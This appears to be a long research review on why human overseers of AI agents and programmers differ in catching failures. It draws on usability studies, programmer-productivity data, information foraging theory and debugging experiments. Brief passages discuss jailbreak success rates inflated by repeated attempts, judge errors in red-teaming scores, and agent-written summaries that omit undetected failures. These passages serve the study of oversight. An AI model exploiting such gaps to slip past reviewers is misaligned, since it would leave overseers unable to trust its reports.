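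Some of the disagreement also arises because evaluators see different evidence, before they make any judgments. In the study with the lowest agreement in Sauro's collection, four teams evaluated a calendar program and found 162 problems, but all four found only one of them. Teams in that series of studies were generally free to choose their own methods, tasks and test users, so they had different evidence. Where evaluators watched the same users, the median agreement was 59%. Watching the same users plausibly explains much of the gap, though the studies differed in other ways too. Two auditors who hold different conversations with a model also have different evidence to judge.

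Evaluators can also disagree about what deserves reporting. Hertzum and Jacobsen blamed part of the effect on vague criteria, which let evaluators accept anything as a usability problem. In signal detection terms, evaluators with the same sensitivity can use different criteria.

Security review shows signs of this as well. Researchers hired 30 developers to review the code of a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and the more experienced developers weren't necessarily more accurate. Those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so some of their apparent skill may have been a greater willingness to flag code, or more time spent looking.

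A person's score also depends on what they happen to review. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* warns that a strong evaluator won't find many problems on every interface. An overseer who knows accounting could likewise do very well on an agent's invoices and poorly on its database code. This difference between people would be repeatable, but it wouldn't be a general talent for oversight.

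### The claim that some programmers are 28 times faster

The best-known claim about individual differences in software work comes from a 1966 experiment by Grant and Sackman. Twelve experienced programmers each debugged two programs. On one, the slowest person took 170 hours and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1.

Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, explains that the ratio of 28 to 1 compares programmers who worked under different conditions. Half worked at a terminal, while the other half handed in their programs and waited two hours for each result. Within a single condition, the largest ratio is 14 to 1. Three programmers also ignored the recommended language and wrote in assembly language, which requires much more detailed instructions, and two of them were the slowest of all. Without those three, the ratio falls to 9.5 to 1.

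The programs also differed in how hard they were to fix. Each person debugged a program they had just written, so someone who made more mistakes while writing it had more to fix.

Prechelt's broader objection is to comparing the best person with the worst, because that ratio tends to grow with the size of the group. A larger group is more likely to include someone even slower. He gathered 1,491 work times from 614 people on 61 tasks and compared the typical person in the slower half of each group with the typical person in the faster half. The slower person usually took about twice as long. Most participants were students, and Prechelt cautioned that working programmers might differ more because their backgrounds vary more.

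People reviewing work for defects differed relatively little in how long they took. Prechelt suggested that differences in ability show up mostly in the quality of a review, because a reviewer can declare it finished at almost any moment. Some of the experiments also gave reviewers a recommended reading speed, which would have made their times more similar. Either way, two overseers who each spend an hour on a transcript may do very different amounts of useful checking.

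McConnell, in *What Does 10x Mean?*, still calls a tenfold difference between programmers with the same experience one of the most replicated results in software engineering research. That is compatible with much of Prechelt's criticism, because researchers may well find a tenfold gap between the fastest and slowest programmers in one group after another without learning whether the same person would be fastest again. To learn that, they need to give the same people several tasks.

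*The Myth of Individual Programmer Productivity* (Nichols, 2020) used records from a training course in which 494 programmers each completed the same ten assignments in C. On a single assignment, the slowest person took up to 55 times as long as the fastest. But about half of the variation came from the same programmers being fast on some assignments and slow on others. All but 12 were faster than average at least once, and 415 were slower than average at least once. When the programmers were ranked on each assignment, a typical programmer's best and worst ranks were 249 places apart.

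The other half of the variation was between people, so lasting differences existed, but it was hard to tell which individuals were faster. Even with ten assignments per person, Nichols could be confident only that the top 5% belonged somewhere in the top 20%. These figures measure how fast people wrote working programs, and people may be more or less consistent at catching somebody else's mistakes. Still, the figures show how misleading it can be to judge someone on one task.

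### What two silent failures per person can reveal

Dissanayake and colleagues gave each participant in the programming experiment only two silent failures. Of the 35 people with a usable result for both, 16 fixed exactly one. The 35 fixed 28 failures in total, so six must have fixed both and 13 neither.

If everyone were equally skilled and had a 39% chance of fixing each failure, about 15% (0.39 × 0.39), or five of the 35 people, would fix both. Another 17 would fix one and 13 would fix neither, which almost exactly matches the actual results.

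Quite different assumptions fit the results about as well as equal skill does, so we can't conclude that the participants were equally skilled. In the last row of the table, for example, half of the participants have a 24% chance and the other half a 54% chance.

| | Fixed both | Fixed one | Fixed neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result | 6 | 16 | 13 |
| Everyone has a 39% chance each time | 5 | 17 | 13 |
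| Everyone has a 28% chance in round one and 51% in round two | 5 | 18 | 12 |
| Half have a 24% chance each time, half have 54% | 6 | 15 | 14 |

In the last row, the better half are more than twice as likely to catch a failure, which would matter a great deal to an employer. Yet the expected results differ from those of identical people by only one or two people in each column. Even if we knew that the two groups existed, we couldn't reliably sort people into them, because about a quarter of those who fixed neither failure would come from the better half.

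Another test of stable skill is whether people who fixed their first silent failure were more likely to fix their second. Ten of the 35 people fixed the first, and six of those ten (60%) fixed the second. Of the 25 who missed the first, 12 (48%) fixed the second. We would expect a difference in this direction if skill were stable, but if one fewer of the ten had fixed the second, the rates would have been 50% and 48%.

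Some flaws were much easier to catch than others, which also makes participants hard to compare. Someone with one easy task and one hard one was likely to fix exactly one flaw regardless of skill, and someone with two hard tasks would look like a weak overseer. The improvement between rounds also makes fixing exactly one flaw more likely, as the third row of the table shows. To separate these effects from skill, researchers would have to estimate each task's difficulty and each person's skill together, and 71 results are too few to do that well.

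The same data offer some evidence of skill. Participants who rated their Python higher tended to fix more of the silent failures, with a rank correlation of 0.34 (p = 0.041). If proficiency had nothing to do with success, a link at least this strong would appear by chance about 4% of the time. Dissanayake and colleagues also looked for links with gender and with experience of AI agents and found none, and testing several links makes it more likely that at least one will look significant by chance. But a score based on only two failures is noisy, which tends to hide even a strong relationship, so the true correlation between knowing Python and catching these failures could well be higher than 0.34.

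### What a study must have to measure skill

To separate skill from luck, a study has to test each overseer on many AI failures. Researchers can then split the failures each overseer saw into two sets and check whether the overseers who do well on one set also do well on the other. If the ranking on the first set doesn't predict the ranking on the second, the study has not found a stable difference between overseers, however wide the gap between the top and bottom scores.

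Even on a fairly long test, chance can have a large effect on scores. Each expert in the *EduPanel* study judged 26 planted errors, and on average they caught 44%. If all the errors were equally hard and all the experts equally good, about a quarter of the experts would still score below 34% or above 54% by chance.

The failures also need to be of several kinds. If every planted flaw is a mishandled edge case in Python, a high score may mean only that the person knows Python's edge cases. Researchers could include, for example, a security hole, an invented source and an agent that worked in the wrong folder, then see whether the same people do well on all of them. Ideally everyone would review the same items. Where that isn't practical, researchers can assign items at random and adjust for their difficulty, much as Ganguli and colleagues did with the versions of their assistant.

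Sound work has to be in the mix too, so that researchers can count false alarms as well as catches.

Comparisons of overseers should give them equal access and time, because extra opportunity can look like skill. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), a paper about attacks meant to get around a model's safety training, gives an example in which every attempt is assumed to have an independent 1% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is then about 60% in 90 attempts and 98% in 400. A red teamer with a free week, or with a script that resends prompts, could therefore look far more skilled than an equally able colleague with an hour. Likewise, an auditor who can search a model's training data could look more skilled than an equally able one who can only chat with the model.

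However, overseers usually decide for themselves when they have checked enough, and giving everyone equal time doesn't test that judgment, which may be part of the skill. Researchers could instead let people stop when they like and record when each person finds each failure. They could then compare what people had found after the same number of minutes and see who stopped too early.

Finally, the scoring has to be equally accurate for everyone. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) gives an example in which two AI systems are equally easy to attack, but the reported success rates average 46% for one and 60% for the other because the judge makes different errors on each system's output. The same could happen to two red teamers with different styles. If the judge tends to mistake rude replies for harmful ones, someone who provokes rudeness will outscore someone who quietly extracts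 dangerous instructions.

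## What does information foraging theory say about where people look and when they stop?

An overseer with 500 transcripts and one afternoon has to choose which ones to open, how long to read each one and when to stop searching. Two people equally good at recognizing a failure could make these choices differently and find very different numbers of failures. Information foraging theory is an attempt to work out which choices are best and to predict the ones people make.

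In *Information foraging*, Pirolli and Card (1999) adapted the theory from optimal foraging theory in biology, which explains how animals look for food in terms of the energy they gain for the time and effort they spend. In the human version, a searcher looks for information and spends mainly time. Researchers have tested the theory mostly on people browsing the web or working on software, so applying it to AI oversight is largely an extrapolation.

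*Information Farming* (2026) describes the theory as three connected models, of patches, scent and diet. A patch is a place where information is clustered, such as a file, a website or a batch of transcripts. Scent is the cues, such as a file name or a one-line summary, that a searcher uses to guess what a patch holds before opening it. A diet is the range of information the searcher chooses to examine. For example, one overseer might look into every failed command but ignore every awkward sentence in the agent's replies.

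### When to leave a patch

A searcher's rate of gain is

R = G / (T_between + T_within)

G is the total value of what the searcher finds, T_between is the time spent moving between patches, and T_within is the time spent inside them. For an overseer, T_between may include loading a new batch of transcripts and working out what the agents were supposed to do.

In his 1976 marginal value theorem, the ecologist Eric Charnov showed that an animal should leave a dwindling food patch when the patch's current yield falls to the average for the whole environment, including travel time. Staying raises the animal's average yield until that point and lowers it afterward.

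Suppose that after t minutes with a batch of transcripts, an overseer has found this many failures on average:

g(t) = 4(1 − e^(−t/10))

The batch contains four failures that the overseer could find. The overseer finds them quickly at first and then more slowly, at a rate of 0.4e^(−t/10) a minute after t minutes. If moving to a new batch takes 5 minutes, the average yield is g(t)/(t + 5), where g(t) is the number found in t minutes. This average is highest when it equals the current rate, which happens when e^(t/10) = 1.5 + t/10. The best stay is therefore about 8.6 minutes, for 0.17 findings a minute. If moving takes only 1 minute, the best stay is about 4.2 minutes, for 0.26 findings a minute.

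| Minutes spent on each batch | Failures found per batch | Found per hour if switching takes 5 minutes | Found per hour if switching takes 1 minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 14.5 |
| 4.2 | 1.4 | 8.9 | 15.8 |
| 8.6 | 2.3 | 10.2 | 14.4 |
| 15 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 11.7 |
| 30 | 3.8 | 6.5 | 7.4 |

The table shows that overseers can leave a batch too early or too late. When switching takes 5 minutes, an overseer who leaves a batch after 2 minutes spends most of the day switching, while one who stays for 30 minutes spends most of the day looking for the last few failures in each batch. They find almost the same number of failures per hour, so a manager who saw only their totals couldn't tell that the first should stay longer and the second should leave sooner.

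Small errors in timing matter little, though. Staying 15 minutes instead of 8.6 reduces the findings by less than a tenth. A slight difference in when overseers stop is therefore unlikely to explain why one finds three times as many failures as another.

The right amount of patience for an overseer also varies from job to job. A stay of 8.6 minutes is ideal with the slow tools but about twice the ideal with the fast ones.

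### What the rate of gain leaves out

An overseer who follows the rule perfectly still leaves 1.7 of the four failures in each batch undiscovered, or 2.6 when switching between batches is fast. That is reasonable if there are always more batches and all failures matter equally, but less so for an auditor deciding whether a model is safe to release, who may care more about one dangerous failure than about twenty minor ones.

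The theory can allow for this by giving serious failures a higher value, but somebody has to set the values. Bryant (2014), in *Information foraging theory*, considered using the theory for military intelligence and ran into this difficulty. Analysts often work on ill-defined problems, and their goals change as they learn more, so it is hard to say in advance what a piece of information is worth. An auditor who doesn't know what might be wrong with a model has much the same problem.

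The rule also depends on the rate of finding relevant items declining over time, which doesn't always happen. *Information Foraging in Information Access Environments* (Pirolli and Card, 1995) analyzed a program that sorted documents into groups and listed the titles in each group. If the relevant titles were scattered randomly through the list, a reader would find them at a constant rate. The rate would decline only if the program put the most promising titles first.

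The same applies to transcripts. In a randomly ordered batch of unrelated transcripts, the last is as likely to contain a failure as the first, so an overseer who found the batch worth starting has no reason to leave halfway. New findings become less frequent if the overseer reads the most suspicious transcripts first, or if later failures repeat earlier ones.

### How much scent is worth

Real batches also differ in how many failures they contain. Suppose half contain six and half contain two, the rate of finding them falls as before, and switching batches takes 5 minutes. An overseer who spends 8.6 minutes on every batch still finds 10.2 failures an hour.

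An overseer who can tell rich batches from poor ones on opening them should spend 11.5 minutes on each rich batch and half a minute on each poor one. In both cases, the overseer is finding 0.19 failures a minute at the time of leaving. This overseer finds 11.4 failures an hour overall. One who can recognize rich batches before opening them, and so never opens a poor one, finds 15.3 an hour until the rich batches run out.

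In this example, good scent raises the total by half even though the overseer is no better at recognizing a failure. Some of what looks like skill at recognizing failures may therefore be knowledge of where to look. Auditors can also get scent from a tool, such as a score that flags suspicious transcripts.

The diet model applies the same reasoning to kinds of information. Bryant gives an example from Pirolli about a woman who runs a business by email. An order earns her $10, while one junk email in a hundred saves her $10, so a junk email is worth 10 cents on average. Either kind of email takes a minute to read. When she gets one order every four hours, reading only orders earns her about 4 cents a minute, including the time between orders. She should read the junk mail too, because it earns 10 cents a minute. When she gets an order every hour, reading only orders earns her about 16 cents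 a minute, and she should ignore the junk.

The amount of junk mail doesn't affect whether it is worth reading. By the same logic, whether an overseer should read minor warnings depends on how often more valuable work comes along, not on how many minor warnings have piled up.

### How people decide when to stop

To follow Charnov's rule exactly, an overseer would need to know the average yield of batches they haven't opened. *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory* lists complete information among the assumptions of the basic patch model. Eliassen (2009) asks how an animal could know the average for its habitat, or even measure its own intake rate when it comes across food by chance.

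The threshold in Charnov's rule may depend on experience. Zalabak (2026) describes it as a running tally of past rewards. If overseers work this way, someone who has just spent a week on a badly flawed model will expect to find problems quickly and may give up too early on a better one. An equally skilled colleague who has just reviewed a series of sound models may stay longer.

Experiments suggest that people respond to how well a search is going. Bryant describes work by Payne, Duggan and Neth in which participants could switch between tasks. The participants' behavior best fitted a rule in which a person starts with a certain amount of time for a task, adds a fixed amount after each success, and leaves when the time runs out.

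However, a patch's early yield can be misleading. *The foraging benefits of information and the penalty of ignorance* (Olsson and Brown, 2006) discusses searchers who are unsure how good a patch is and learn by sampling it. The best yield at which to leave sometimes rises the longer they have searched the patch. A slow start may be bad luck in a rich patch, so it can be worth tolerating for a while.

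Bryant also describes research on skim reading, in which people read a section until they were no longer learning enough from it and then moved to the next. This works only if the beginning of a section is a good guide to the rest, and the beginning of an agent's transcript can be a very poor one. The agent that built a website in the wrong folder worked for many steps before any error message appeared, so a skimming overseer could have moved on by then.

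In their 1995 paper, Pirolli and Card use the optimum to describe what would be advantageous, and they accept that people work with limited information and often settle for a choice that is good enough. Someone who departs from Charnov's rule therefore doesn't refute the theory, which makes the theory harder to test. Its more specific predictions about where people go next are easier to check.

### Predicting where programmers look

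Lawrance, Bogart and colleagues (2013), in *How Programmers Debug, Revisited*, turned the theory into a computer model of a programmer looking for a bug. The model, PFIS (Programmer Flow by Information Scent), needs only the source code, the bug report and the programmer's starting point. It works in four steps:

1. It maps the links in the code, meaning the places a programmer can reach with one click, such as the definition of a function from a line that uses it.
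2. It collects the words near each link. A compound name such as "getSafeXMLFeedURL" becomes separate words, and the model drops very common ones.
3. It gives each link a scent score by comparing those words with the words in the bug report. A match on a word that is rare in the rest of the code counts for more.
4. It turns the scores into probabilities and simulates programmers moving through the code, more of them along the links with stronger scent.

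The score in step 3 is a cosine similarity. If a_i is the weight of word i near the link and b_i is its weight in the bug report, then

scent = Σ a_i b_i / (√Σ a_i² × √Σ b_i²)

The score is 0 if the link and the report share no words, and 1 if they use the same words in the same proportions.

To test the model, the researchers observed ten professional programmers at IBM working on an unfamiliar newsreader with about 80,000 lines of code. Each spent up to an hour on each of two real reports. One described garbled characters in headlines, and the other asked for a feature to remove old news items.

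For the garbled characters, PFIS predicted the programmers' movements far better than chance, but not precisely enough to identify which file a particular person would open. To include the programmer's actual next location 90% of the time, its list of predictions would also have to include about 20% of the wrong locations, or about 200 in a program with 1,000 possible locations.

For the missing feature, PFIS did worse than a simpler method that compared the report with the full text of each possible destination and ignored the links. The study used only two reports, so it can't show which result is more typical.

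Other work suggests that habit explains some of the movement. Singh, Henley and colleagues (2017), in *An empirical evaluation of models of programmer navigation*, found that a model based on how recently a programmer had visited a place was significantly more accurate than the other models they tested. Programmers may spend much of their time going back and forth between a few familiar places. People's goals also change as they work. *Reactive information foraging for evolving goals* (2010) introduced a version of PFIS that allows for this, and over seven months it predicted programmers' daily movements well.

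### Scent and hypotheses

The ten programmers at IBM thought aloud as they worked. They talked about scent roughly four times as often as they stated a hypothesis about where the bug was or how to fix it. Talk about scent included saying what they hoped to find or that a file looked promising. Some programmers stated only one or two new hypotheses for a whole bug.

Lawrance and colleagues compare this with an earlier collection of 78 programmers' stories about difficult bugs. In 27 of the stories, the programmer gathered data with at most a rough idea of what to look for, while only four described a controlled experiment.

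These counts may understate how much the programmers hypothesized. Programmers can talk about a name on the screen more easily than a half-formed theory, and one who says "getTitle?" may have an unspoken reason for looking there. Lawrance and colleagues acknowledge both problems but argue that scent is still the more useful concept for tool builders, because a tool can analyze the words on the screen but not a programmer's thoughts. In their data, the bug report was a better predictor of where programmers went than the programmers' own statements were.

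This seems to conflict with the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which people needed an idea of what could be wrong to expose a silent failure. But the programmers at IBM started with a report that described the problem, so they could make progress by looking for related code. Someone reviewing work that looks sound has no such report.

The IBM study also shows where programmers went, but not whether those were the right places to look. The researchers deliberately chose problems too hard to solve in an hour because they were more interested in navigation than in fixes.

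A separate study, *Can information foraging pick the fix?* by Lawrance, Bellamy and colleagues, comes closer to measuring success. It compared the text of 228 bug reports and 25 feature requests with the source code and checked which files developers had changed in response. Word similarity narrowed down the right files quite well. That supports following scent when someone has already noticed and described a failure.

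### Developers' predictions of value and cost

A searcher chooses between patches without knowing what they contain. According to Henley (2021), in *A theory of how developers seek information*, a developer guesses how valuable each option will be and how much effort it will take, then picks the one with the most value for the effort.

The guesses are often wrong. Piorkowski, Henley and colleagues (2016) found in *Foraging and navigations, fundamentally* that more than half of developers' choices about where to go next produced less value than the developers predicted, and nearly 40% took more effort than predicted.

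This doesn't necessarily mean that developers are too optimistic. If their predictions were unbiased but imprecise, about half of their choices would still disappoint them. People also tend to choose the option that looks best, which is often one they have overrated. A better test of skill would be whether some people's predictions are consistently closer to what they find.

Better estimates seem to help. The University of Cincinnati's UC Magazine describes an experiment in which 20 programmers searched websites for useful code. They finished sooner when a tool estimated how much of it each site contained and how hard it would be to find.

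An overseer might estimate the value of a transcript from its length, its summary or the agent's own report of success. If the agent wrote the summary, it will leave out any failure the agent didn't detect. The overseer may then skip the transcript that most needs reading.

### Failures with little scent

PFIS needs a bug report to calculate scent, and a silent failure doesn't have one. The overseer has to describe the problem instead, by thinking of something that could be wrong, and then look for signs of it.

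This may help explain why programmers fixed the billing flaw far more often than the class-time flaw. The billing instructions mentioned refunds, which gave people a word to look for in the code. But the two tasks also differed in other ways, and they weren't designed to test this explanation.

Silent failures also make it harder to know when to stop. Suppose a piece of work has a 50% chance of containing a failure, and the overseer has a steady chance of finding it if it is there. If the failure is fairly visible and takes 10 minutes to find on average, then after 10 minutes without a finding, the probability that the work contains a failure drops from 50% to 27%. If the failure is silent and takes an hour to find on average, the probability drops only to 46% after the same 10 minutes.

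An overseer used to visible failures could take finding nothing in those 10 minutes as good evidence that the work is sound. The stopping rule from the task-switching experiments would make matters worse, because under it a person who finds nothing never adds time to the search.

The diet model suggests that ignoring silent failures can be a sensible response to how an organization measures work. If a silent failure takes six times as long to find as a visible one but counts the same, someone judged by the number of findings should look for visible failures whenever there are enough of them. Some of Anthropic's early red teamers reused one template, which was an efficient way to earn pay even though it explored the model's weaknesses poorly. An employer who wants people to search for silent failures may need to reward those findings more.

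Work applying the theory to AI is mostly about how people seek information, not whether they catch failures. *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents* (2017) used the theory to study what people look for when they try to understand an AI that plays a strategy game. The patches were places on the game map and tabs with extra information.

*Revisiting Human Information Foraging* (2024) considers people who get information by questioning a chatbot, which involves much less moving between patches than browsing the web. The paper proposes hypotheses for others to test. An overseer who questions an agent about its work is in a similar situation. They choose a question instead of a file and see only what the agent puts in its answer.

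### Average behavior and individual differences

PFIS describes programmers in general better than it distinguishes between them. In an earlier test, reported in *Using information scent to model the dynamic foraging behavior of programmers*, Lawrance, Bellamy and colleagues found that it performed close to programmers' combined decisions about where to go, and significantly better than individual programmers' decisions. Given the same code, report and starting point, the model makes the same prediction for everyone.

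The theory allows for differences between people. Two overseers may read the same cues differently, expect different yields or need different amounts of time to understand a new batch. They may also follow scent to different degrees, just as some programmers read code methodically while others jump to whatever looks relevant. Jumping ahead should work well only when the cues are reliable.

Where people look depends partly on the task they are given. In *To fix or to learn?*, Piorkowski, Fleming and colleagues (2015) gave 11 developers the same bug and told about half to fix it and the rest to learn enough to help someone else fix it. The two groups searched different kinds of patches, used different kinds of information, and succeeded with different tactics. With so few people, some of the contrast may come from who was in each group. Still, the result suggests that an overseer who has to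 approve or reject a piece of work may search it differently from one who has to explain how it works.

To test whether foraging is a stable skill, researchers would have to vary the yields and switching times across several sets of transcripts. They could then see whether some people consistently choose richer batches, and whether the same people leave too early or stay too long each time.

Information foraging theory covers how people reach information but not how they interpret it, and even a perfect forager can miss a failure by misinterpreting what they find. In the programming experiment, some participants exposed a silent failure but didn't see what the evidence meant, and better foraging would not have helped them.

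## Which debugging strategies separate programmers who find faults from those who do not?

To find a fault in unfamiliar code, a programmer has to find the right part of the code and then see what is wrong with it. Researchers have compared programmers who do this well with those who do it badly, usually by recording them at work. None of these studies involved overseeing AI, and in some the participants changed or redesigned working software instead of finding a fault, so applying the results to overseers is an extrapolation.

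### Five developers and one check box

Robillard, Coelho and Murphy (2004), in *How Effective Developers Investigate Source Code*, asked five developers to make the same change to a text editor of about 65,000 lines. The editor automatically saved backup copies of open files, and the developers had to add a check box that turned this feature off. One of the researchers had made the change with about 65 lines of code in six files. The developers received a list of requirements, eight tests and the names of two relevant parts of the program. They had an hour to investigate the code without changing it, then two hours to make the change.

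Two developers finished in just over an hour, one with an ideal solution and the other with a very small error. Two others used nearly the full two hours and still had no working solution. The fifth produced a solution that worked but was poorly built.

Robillard and colleagues concluded from the screen recordings that the successful pair had been methodical and the unsuccessful pair opportunistic. During the first hour, the methodical developers looked at more of the program's methods, which are named blocks of code that each do one job. They relied more on searching for a name or using the programming tool to find where else the program used it. They also wrote down which methods they would change, then changed almost exactly those. The opportunistic developers scrolled and guessed more, and kept going back to the same few methods. One of them wrote a ten-step plan, but it listed things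 to find out and named no methods to change.

Programmers could be methodical without reading everything. Robillard and colleagues mention an earlier study in which 20 programmers modified a 250-line program, and those who studied it line by line made fewer errors than those who read only what they thought they needed. Reading every line is practical for 250 lines but not for 65,000. Similarly, an overseer with one short transcript probably has time to read all of it, but one with thousands needs a plan for choosing what to read.

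One of the unsuccessful developers scrolled to the crucial method and paused while the word "Autosave" was visible, then moved on without using it. The three developers with working solutions had all reached the same method by following a reference from other code. Robillard and colleagues suggest that people notice relevant code only when they are searching for it, much as most of the radiologists looking for nodules did not notice a gorilla. That is plausible, but the evidence is one pause in one recording. The developer may have read the method and failed to see why it mattered.

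### The trouble with explaining success afterwards

Robillard and colleagues decided who had succeeded and then looked for behavior that set those people apart. With only two successful and two unsuccessful developers to compare, some differences will appear by chance. Suppose we rank the four on a habit that has nothing to do with success, such as how often they stretch. Six pairs are equally likely to take the top two places, and in two of those cases the top pair is either both successful developers or both unsuccessful ones. An irrelevant habit therefore has a one-in-three chance of separating the two groups perfectly.

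The habits may also result from how well a developer understands the code, rather than cause that understanding. A developer who can't work out what a method does has to keep returning to it, and one who doesn't know which methods matter can't name them in a plan. Telling them to return less often or write a better plan might not help. Robillard and colleagues offer several explanations for the repeated visits, including poor memory for code and difficulty judging which methods are important.

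Good searching was evidently not enough for the fifth developer. During the first hour, this person looked at the code in much the same way as the successful pair and used searches similarly, but planned changes to three methods, ended up changing seven and built a mediocre solution.

Experience does not fully explain the results either. The two who failed had the least programming experience, but the two who did best were not the two with the most.

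### Patterns in 1,705 recorded sessions

A much larger set of recordings avoids the problem of small numbers but introduces others. Soh and Guéhéneuc (2013), in *Towards the exploration strategies by mining Mylyns' interaction histories*, analyzed 1,705 sessions from four open-source projects whose developers used a tool that logs every part of the program they open or edit. They measured how evenly each developer spread their visits, using the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income:

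Gini = Σ |vᵢ − vⱼ| ÷ (2n²μ)

Here vᵢ is the number of visits to part i of the program, n is the number of parts visited, μ is the average number of visits per part, and the sum runs over every ordered pair of parts. If a developer visits four parts five times each, the index is 0. If they visit one part 17 times and the other three once each, it is 0.6. Soh and Guéhéneuc called a session "extended" if the index was below 0.4 and "centralized" otherwise. They chose the cut-off that best matched the judgments of three doctoral students who looked at diagrams of some sessions.

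About 72% of the sessions were extended. These took an average of 4.6 hours, compared with 14.9 hours for centralized sessions. Robillard's methodical developers had revisited methods less often, so Soh and Guéhéneuc inferred that methodical developers carried out the extended sessions and opportunistic developers the centralized ones.

The difficulty of the problem is a simpler explanation for the difference in time. Someone who fixes an easy problem by opening three parts of the program once each gets an index of 0, so the session counts as extended even if the person was careless. A hard problem takes longer and gives the developer more reasons to keep returning to the same place. Centralized sessions were also more common when work stretched over several days, perhaps because people had to refresh their memory. The logs don't measure how well anyone did the work, so we can't tell from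 the study whether spreading visits evenly leads to success.

### Sixteen programmers and a flag that stayed on

In Vessey (1985), *Expertise in debugging computer programs*, sixteen professional programmers at a government computer center in Brisbane thought aloud while they debugged a program that printed a sales report. The report was supposed to show a branch number only when the branch changed, but after the first change it repeated the number on every line. The program used a marker, or flag, to record that the branch had changed, and Vessey had removed the line that switched the flag off. Half of the programmers debugged this version, and the other half debugged one with the same fault in the code for customer numbers. Everyone received the code, some input data, and both the correct and the incorrect report.

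Vessey first asked managers to pick eight experts and eight novices. The managers chose mainly by length of experience, and their experts were only slightly faster at debugging, averaging 20 minutes 24 seconds against the novices' 23 minutes 19 seconds. The fastest person, who finished in under nine minutes, had worked as a programmer for two weeks.

Vessey then used the recordings to reclassify the same people, counting as experts those who switched less often between activities, went back less often to check what the problem was, and moved around less in the material. The new experts averaged 15 minutes 40 seconds, and the new novices averaged 28 minutes 3 seconds. All five people who proposed a wrong repair were in the new novice group.

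This looks like a much better way to identify experts, but it is partly circular because people who spend longer on a problem have more time to switch activities and move around. Sorting people by these counts will therefore tend to group the slow ones. Vessey recommended testing whether the method sorts people consistently.

The programmers' comments on the fault are more informative. They stated 19 hypotheses in total, and only two, both from the same expert, were about the flag. The experts' first guesses were no better than the novices'. The most common guess, made nine times, was that the program failed to clear each line before printing the next. That fault would have made the numbers repeat from the top of the report, but the first part of the report was correct. Vessey points out that people tended to look for the statement they thought was missing instead of asking what the report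 would look like without it.

Four programmers, all in the novice group, were so sure of an early hypothesis that they did not work out how the program operated or properly test their proposed repair. The experts were less committed to their guesses and built up an understanding of the whole program as they read. One novice found the fault after about 13 and a half minutes but, because he didn't know how the program worked, spent another 25 minutes convincing himself that it was the fault.

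### Searching forward or backward

In a forward search, a programmer starts at the beginning of a program and follows what it does until something looks wrong. In a backward search, the programmer starts from the wrong result and looks for what could have produced it. In Vessey's program, a backward search would begin with the repeated branch number and go to the code that prints it, then to the condition under which the program fills in the number, and then to the flag that makes the condition true. Vessey described this as the most efficient route but thought it very unlikely that anyone would take it without first learning more about the program.

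Most of the programmers read forward. Five of the eight experts read the main parts in the order they appeared in the listing, and two read them in the order the computer would run them. Among the novices, two followed the listing and four the order of execution. One expert and one novice went straight to the part they suspected, which did contain the fault, but the expert still took about 10 minutes to identify it and the novice about 20.

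In four experiments, students who knew the programming language LISP reasonably well had trouble finding the line that contained a bug, but could usually fix the bug once they had found it. They searched their own programs differently from other students' programs. How they searched affected which lines they examined, but had little effect on whether they could recognize and correct the error once they had settled on a line.

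In these experiments, a better search gave people more chances to recognize a bug but did not make them better at recognizing one. The bugs were mostly slips by people who knew the language, so the students knew what the correct code should look like. Recognizing a bug can be much harder. The programmers who judged AI-written assertions had only one line to assess, yet they caught only about half of the incorrect ones.

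### What experienced developers recognize

*Program Comprehension as Fact Finding* (LaToza, Garlan and colleagues, 2007) found no difference in how much code experts and novices examined. If experts were simply better searchers, we might expect them to examine more code, or to examine it in a better order. The researchers gave 13 developers two problems in the same text editor that Robillard's group had used, with an hour and a half for each. The program worked, but parts of its design were poor, and the developers had to find out why and improve them. The researchers classed three of the developers as experts and the other ten as novices, although the novices had up to three years of industry experience.

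In one problem, the program updated its status bar six or seven times whenever the user switched to another file. All three experts, but none of the novices, proposed turning the updates off during the switch, which could reduce them to one. In the other problem, two of the three experts and none of the novices dealt with the underlying cause.

The experts looked at about as many parts of the code as the novices, but they understood what they saw more quickly. After one minute, an expert said of a central piece of code, "Well this is just updating a cache", meaning that it refreshed a stored copy of a result. A novice who had spent more than 12 minutes on the same code was still describing it statement by statement 51 minutes into the task.

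This kind of recognition also saved the experts some useless searching. Several novices investigated the variable "showCaretStatus", hoping it would let them stop the extra updates, but it only controlled whether the status bar showed the cursor's position. None of the experts spent time on it, probably because they could guess what it did from its name. In the terms of foraging theory, the name had a different scent for the experts than for the novices because the experts knew more.

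The comparison has weaknesses. One of the three experts had only three years of experience, the same as two of the novices. LaToza and colleagues counted him as an expert partly because he made the same change as the other two experts on one of the problems, so his results can't be independent evidence that experts make better changes. Another expert had taken part in an earlier study of a different part of the same program. The researchers also chose what to compare after watching the recordings, as Robillard's group had.

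An older comparison supports this. According to LaToza and colleagues, Gugerty and Olson found in 1986 that experts debugged faster because they generated better hypotheses while studying less code. That conflicts with Vessey's finding that experts' first guesses were no better. The quality of a first guess may depend on how familiar the fault is, and Vessey chose a simple sales report so that knowing the subject would give no one an advantage.

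### Having the right hypothesis early

In *Using Hypotheses as a Debugging Aid*, Alaboudi and LaToza (2020) tested the role of hypotheses more directly. Twenty developers from a graduate course, many of whom also worked full-time in software, each debugged three web programs of 36 to 45 lines. For the first seven minutes they could only watch the program misbehave. They then had ten minutes to read the code and documentation, followed by 20 minutes to run the code and try to fix it. At each stage they wrote down what they thought was wrong, so the researchers also saw the ideas they later gave up.

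The developers typically formed only two hypotheses per fault. In the first stage, 11% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 39% across all three stages. Developers who had the correct hypothesis by the end of the second stage were about five times as likely to fix the fault. This alone doesn't show that having the correct hypothesis caused the success, because developers who knew the technology would be better at both guessing the cause and fixing the fault.

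The researchers also varied the help developers received. For some tasks, a developer got two possible locations of the fault. For others, the developer got two possible explanations, with steps for testing each. In both cases, one was right and the other wrong. The explanations made developers six times as likely to succeed, but the locations made no significant difference.

One of the faults shows why a location may not help. The program requested all the items on a page with a certain label, then treated the resulting list as a single item. The line looks normal to someone who doesn't know that this command returns a list. The explanation supplies that fact, but pointing to the line doesn't.

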